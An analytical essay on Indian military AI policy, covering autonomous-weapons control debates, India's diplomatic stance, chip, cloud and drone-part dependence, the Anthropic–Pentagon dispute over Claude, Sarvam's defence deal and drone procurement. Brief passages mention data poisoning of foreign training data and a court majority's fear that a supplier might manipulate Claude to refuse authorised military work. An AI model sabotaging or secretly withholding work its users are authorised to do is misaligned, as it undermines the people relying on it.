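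Anand and Nagaich want significant human control over critical decisions, including targeting and the release of weapons. They call this an "established norm", although they also write that there is no treaty or even consensus on regulating LAWS. Presumably they mean that most armed forces say they keep such control. They would let AI's role grow from decision support to semi-autonomous weapons as systems pass their tests. That is reasonable, but they don't say what test results would justify the next step. They also urge every country to publish its red lines, but they don't propose any for India.

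Vinayak Rajpurohit, a former research intern at MP-IDSA, is the most enthusiastic of these authors about autonomous weapons. In *Force Multipliers*, Rajpurohit (2026) argues that they are fast, persistent and precise, and that they are expendable because a commander can send one into a heavily defended area without risking a pilot. He still wants clear rules of engagement for "autonomous lethal actions" and guidelines that ensure human intervention. These demands conflict if intervention means approving each attack, because he defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further human input. They are compatible if a person only has to be able to stop the weapon, but that person needs enough time to do so.

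Most of Rajpurohit's evidence concerns remotely flown drones and software that supports commanders or identifies targets, rather than weapons that choose targets themselves. He cites Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2 drones and small first-person-view drones in Ukraine, but people fly both remotely. Ukraine's Delta system, which he says cut the time from finding a target to engaging it from as much as 72 hours to two minutes, is battle management software. Israel's Lavender, by his description, picks out suspected militants as potential targets for bombing. These examples show that cheap drones and fast data are valuable, but they show very little about what happens when a weapon chooses for itself. Rajpurohit more or less accepts this when he concludes that future wars will depend mainly on AI-assisted surveillance and targeting and less on fully independent lethal machines.

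Pradhan is stricter about weapons. In MP-IDSA's *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, she wants planners to ensure that any Indian prototype has "meaningful human-in-the-loop controls". Taken literally, that would require human approval before each attack. Jamming makes this difficult, because a drone that needs permission has to turn back, circle or crash when it loses its radio link, while one that can decide for itself can continue. An army that has lost enough drones this way will be tempted to drop the approval step, and it's unclear whether Pradhan would allow any exception.

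### What the government says

India's official position is less restrictive than Pradhan's advice on prototypes. The government holds that the laws of war apply fully to lethal autonomous weapons and that people must answer for what their weapons do. But it considers a binding treaty premature and prefers a voluntary political declaration based on eleven guiding principles from 2019. The principles came out of talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts especially harmful arms.

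Pradhan defends this on security grounds. India has two nuclear-armed rivals, and it has long refused treaties it thought would bind it unfairly, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A ban might also discourage useful civilian technology. Yet her paper lists China and Pakistan among the roughly 30 states that support a complete ban. Their support may well be insincere, since a state can endorse a ban it never expects to take effect, but it still complicates the argument that a ban would favour India's rivals.

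She points out that the CCW prohibits lasers designed to blind people but not other lasers, and uses this to argue that law should judge a weapon by its effects. But the example also supports a narrow treaty on LAWS, since the laser prohibition is legally binding and hasn't stopped anyone from using lasers in surgery or rangefinding. A LAWS treaty might work in the same way, provided that states could agree on what to prohibit.

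Pradhan reports that only 35 of the more than 80 countries at a February 2026 summit on responsible military AI in Spain signed its voluntary concluding document, and that the major powers all abstained. Anand and Nagaich think neither strict controls nor a blanket ban is feasible, so they favour confidence-building measures like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Their proposals include incident reports, a shared glossary and joint exercises on AI-related crises. They admit that verification is difficult. An inspector can count missiles but couldn't tell by looking at a drone whether a software update had removed its approval step. Promises about behaviour are easier to check. India and Pakistan could, for instance, agree to telephone each other whenever an unmanned aircraft strays across the Line of Control.

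India's main official tool for assessing these systems is Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI), a framework from the state Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO). Mohan says it came out in October 2024. An Indian delegate, Kamaljeet Sehrawat, presented it to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2026, according to IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026). Pradhan says the framework covers reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy, and assesses defence AI projects according to risk. These are mostly qualities of a system, and a very reliable system can still operate without anyone's approval, so ETAI could support Mohan's rule but can't replace it.

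The three services also have a joint AI policy, which Manu Pubby reported in the Economic Times on 17 March 2026. Two months later, Mohan was still asking for a common doctrine on autonomous targeting, so either the policy didn't settle the matter or he wasn't satisfied with how it did.

At the UN Security Council in November 2026, India's diplomats again called for human oversight of AI in armed conflict, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026). That month the CCW talks in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia blocked formal negotiations, and the 128 countries agreed to keep talking until 2028, writes Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. American opposition also weakened the text, which leaves open whether any future measures will be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN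 talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Pradhan had wanted the subject to stay within the CCW and out of a binding treaty for now, and it probably will for at least two more years.

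## Which imports worry them, and would their remedies reduce dependence?

Mohan worries that a rule requiring an officer to approve every strike is of little use if the software stops working when it is needed. The first of the three gaps he sees in India's readiness is technology sovereignty, roughly the ability to build, run and repair a technology without a foreign supplier's consent. He writes that India's AI runs on foreign cloud services and that its critical chips come from Taiwan and China.

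His source is a technology company's blog post about the top five "sovereign" AI cloud providers in India, an odd source for the claim because these are Indian alternatives to the foreign services. He also writes about India's AI as a whole and gives no evidence about military systems. The Army called the intelligence application it used in Operation Sindoor home-grown, so the Army may depend on foreign clouds much less than a bank or a start-up does.

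### What a supplier could do

Mohan is right about Taiwan. Nvidia, the American company whose processors most AI developers use, relies on a Taiwanese manufacturer to make its most advanced ones. China matters less for these, though it makes many of the simpler chips in radios and motors. He leaves out the United States, which decides who may buy Nvidia's best processors. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule capping sales of advanced AI chips to most countries, including India, but withdrew it in May before the caps took effect. Processors that India already owns keep working under export controls like these, but the controls can limit the Army's ability to replace them or buy more.

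A cloud provider can do harm much faster, because the customer's programs and files are on its machines. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services, including email, to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them within days, after Nayara went to the Delhi High Court. A refinery can survive such an interruption, but one of the same length could last for much of a conflict as short as Operation Sindoor, which took four days. American law can also require an American company to hand over data it stores abroad.

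India probably depends least on foreigners for data. The Army's system draws on 26 years of Pakistani radio emissions from the Army's own archive, and no foreign company could have sold it a better one. Bhardwaj's warning about data poisoning applies to training data from elsewhere, because a developer who downloads a foreign collection of labelled vehicle pictures can't easily tell whether somebody has mislabelled a few hundred of them.

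Drones need motors, batteries, cameras and radios as well as chips and software. In February 2025 Indian newspapers reported that the defence ministry had cancelled orders for 400 Army drones because they contained Chinese parts. A Chinese supplier could stop deliveries during a border crisis, or hidden code in a flight controller could reveal the drone's position.

Satellite navigation is another import. In the CAPSS paper *Indian Airpower in the Age of Denial* (2026), Sameer Joshi calls the Air Force's reliance on GPS a strategic vulnerability because China could deny it. (He is not the Joshi who commented on Rana's speech about Yangtse.) The United States runs GPS and could restrict it too, though Joshi mentions only China. He wants India's own system, NavIC, on every combat platform but concedes that the Indian space agency is late in deploying it.

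With AI models, the supplier may forbid a use that the military wants. The best-known case happened in the United States in 2026.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The American company Anthropic makes the AI model Claude, which US defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

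The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute in detail. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that these exceptions concerned broad areas of use and that operational decisions belonged to the military.

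On 24 February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products on 27 February, and Hegseth formally applied the label on 3 March.

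The government used two statutes, and two courts have reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. By then nobody disputed that Anthropic lacked any back door into Claude once it was running on a national security system. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

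On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label under the other statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorised work, as reported by Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

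Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and it was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The full court will probably agree to do so, argues Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

### What Mohan makes of it

Mohan gives two accounts of the Pentagon's risk label in consecutive paragraphs, and only the second fits the record. In the first, Amodei admitted that he couldn't guarantee his systems' reliability, and the Pentagon "thus" labelled the company a risk because Claude was unpredictable. Mohan's source for this is a report on global catastrophic risks that appears to date from December 2025, before the label existed. In the second, the Pentagon demanded to use Claude for all lawful purposes, Anthropic refused to remove two guardrails,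 and the Pentagon blacklisted the company.

The first account has some basis, because Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. But that was Anthropic's reason for refusing, and the appeals court called the refusal the "impetus" for the label in an April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The September majority accepted that Claude might be unreliable in military operations, but ABC News attributes that finding to Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute. The worry was that Claude might refuse a task, rather than perform it incorrectly.

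The dispute was over terms of use, so the important questions for India are what the contract permits and whose machines run the model. If the problem had been unpredictability, an Indian model would have it too, and the remedy would be better testing. According to the District Court, Anthropic's limits for the Pentagon were purely contractual, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. A military that reaches a model through the supplier's own cloud may lose access the same day a dispute begins. If it runs the model on machines outside the supplier's control, it can keep using it during the dispute, though it may lose updates.

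Mohan is also troubled that Claude remained in use inside Maven after the ban. According to Clearinghouse, the Pentagon had required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, so its continued use is less puzzling than he suggests. He uses the episode to argue that nobody had settled who is accountable for such a system. He bases his case for technology sovereignty on cloud computing and chips instead.

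Business Today's *AI in warfare* (2026) presents India's plans as a way to avoid depending on foreign AI after the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. But Anthropic is an American company, so buying from a domestic supplier didn't prevent that quarrel. It did give the government leverage, since Hegseth could threaten to compel the company by law. India could hardly do that to an American company, but it might be able to do it to an Indian one. Buying at home therefore gives the government more power over a supplier, but doesn't ensure that the supplier will agree to every mission.

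### Sarvam and the 300 crore centre

Mohan wants India to prioritise a sovereign cloud, the DRDO's work on semiconductors and edge computing, and the India AI Mission, which subsidises computing for Indian developers. He lists these in a single sentence, and his source is a think-tank commentary. The government's most visible step has been to turn to Sarvam, a Bengaluru company that launched its own large language models in February 2026.

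In April 2026 Business Today reported that Sarvam and other Indian start-ups were in "advanced talks" with the defence ministry about a centre of excellence costing 300 crore rupees (around $35 million). The centre would train systems for surveillance, reconnaissance and decision support on Indian data, including data on terrain and climate. The report relied on the Economic Times, which cited unnamed sources. The sum equals three years of the Defence AI Project Agency's allotment but is less than a fifth of the ceiling on Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon.

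Sarvam then signed a five-year memorandum of understanding with the Integrated Defence Staff in October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026). All three services will get access to the same models and mapping systems, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam to build AI framework for Army, Navy and Air Force* (2026). The work includes target acquisition and combining data between sensors and weapons, with people overseeing operational decisions. Sarvam's separate defence division, Chanakya, will do the work using models such as Sarvam 105B.

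Business Standard doesn't mention the 300 crore centre. The memorandum may have replaced it, or the talks may be continuing separately, so the centre is best treated as a proposal. A memorandum is usually a framework for later contracts, which will determine how much software the services receive.

Sarvam says its aim is AI "built in India and deployed on sovereign infrastructure", but it trained its models on imported Nvidia processors. The government subsidises Sarvam's computing through the India AI Mission and may take a stake of 1 to 2 per cent in return, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. A stake that small wouldn't give the government control of Sarvam or Nvidia.

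If Washington stopped all sales of AI processors to India, Sarvam 105B would keep running. The model has 105 billion parameters, the numbers a developer adjusts during training, which take up 105 gigabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two could hold the whole model and leave 55 gigabytes for running it. Serving many users at once would take more processors, but a headquarters could keep spares and continue using the model for years.

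Training a successor is much harder because it can occupy thousands of processors for weeks or months. An embargo would therefore leave the Army with a working model that slowly went out of date. That is far better than losing access overnight and is probably the strongest practical argument for Indian models, but India would still depend on imports for each new generation.

A domestic cloud would have similar limits. It would put the data under Indian control and make a repeat of the Nayara episode less likely, but its servers would need the same imported processors. Indian chips seem more promising in drones and sensors. A program that recognises a few kinds of vehicle can run on a far simpler processor than a large language model needs, and most of Bhardwaj's small tactical tools are programs of this kind. Mohan doesn't say which chips India should try to make first.

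### A thousand drones in two years

Joshi is chief executive of NewSpace Research & Technologies, an Indian drone company. CAPSS published his paper in June 2026 with his job on the title page. He says the Air Force has only 29 to 31 combat squadrons against an authorised 42, and will have about 36 by 2035 even if every fighter programme goes well. He thinks uncrewed aircraft are the only way to fill the gap in time. He wants an order for more than 1,000 armed drones, cheap enough to lose in combat, within about 24 months.

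A Tejas Mk1A fighter costs about 550 crore rupees, and Joshi estimates that the CATS Warrior, a drone meant to fly alongside it, would cost 25 to 30 crore. At those prices, one Tejas costs as much as 18 to 22 drones. But the Tejas price includes weapons, training and infrastructure, and Joshi doesn't say whether the drone estimate does. He also writes that the drones would provide "perhaps 40–60%" of the fighter's combat utility, without explaining how he measured it. If the drones need costly new bases and data links, the comparison could be much less favourable to them.

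At the Warrior's estimated price, 1,000 drones would cost 25,000 to 30,000 crore rupees. The 300 crore that the AI centre might receive would buy ten to twelve. Joshi wants a competition open to private companies, with production contracts for the top two entrants. He also wants public funding for a new private-sector prototype. His own company, whose Abhimanyu he lists among India's existing programmes, could benefit from both proposals. That doesn't make his account of the squadron shortage wrong, but a buyer should get the drone costs and delivery dates from somebody else.

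Joshi writes that none of his recommendations needs foreign approval beyond what India already has. Yet in his own table he attributes delays to the Tejas to a shortage of American F404 engines. He describes the world market in drone engines, radios and targeting equipment mainly as an opportunity for Indian companies, and doesn't discuss how many of these parts India would have to import for its own 1,000 aircraft. A manufacturer used to orders in the tens and suddenly asked for hundreds will buy whatever parts are available, and more of them are likely to be foreign when the deadline is tighter.

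He also makes a good argument against waiting. Countries that build these drones now are setting the standards for data links and weapon connections, which latecomers may have to adopt. By that reasoning, a slow programme using only Indian parts could still leave India dependent on foreign designs.

Lieutenant General Shukla also favours speed. He is impatient for India to use AI, but a foreign system would meet that demand as well as an Indian one, so it is not a call for self-reliance.

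Imported equipment can win battles. Joshi credits a Russian-made S-400 air defence system with the shot that turned the air war during Operation Sindoor. He attributes Pakistan's early advantage to a network of Chinese fighters, missiles and data links, together with a Swedish radar aircraft. Both countries could fight despite depending heavily on foreign suppliers. Fighting would be much harder if a major supplier objected to the war or was itself the enemy, which is why Chinese parts are more dangerous for India than French or Russian ones.

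Stockpiling is one way to buy quickly without accepting all of this risk. Joshi proposes stockpiling enough munitions for 90 days of fighting and paying manufacturers to keep spare capacity. The same approach would suit processors, motors and batteries, though he doesn't extend it to them. A stock of 1,000 drones would cover losses of about 11 a day over 90 days, so spare parts would matter quite soon. Stockpiling can't protect systems that run on a foreign cloud, which is a reason to move them first.

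The ministry could also accept some imported parts in the first batch of drones and require Indian replacements in later batches, by dates set in the contract. It would need to check the parts before signing. Cancelling the 400 drones after ordering them delayed the Army and did not lead to the production of any Indian motors.
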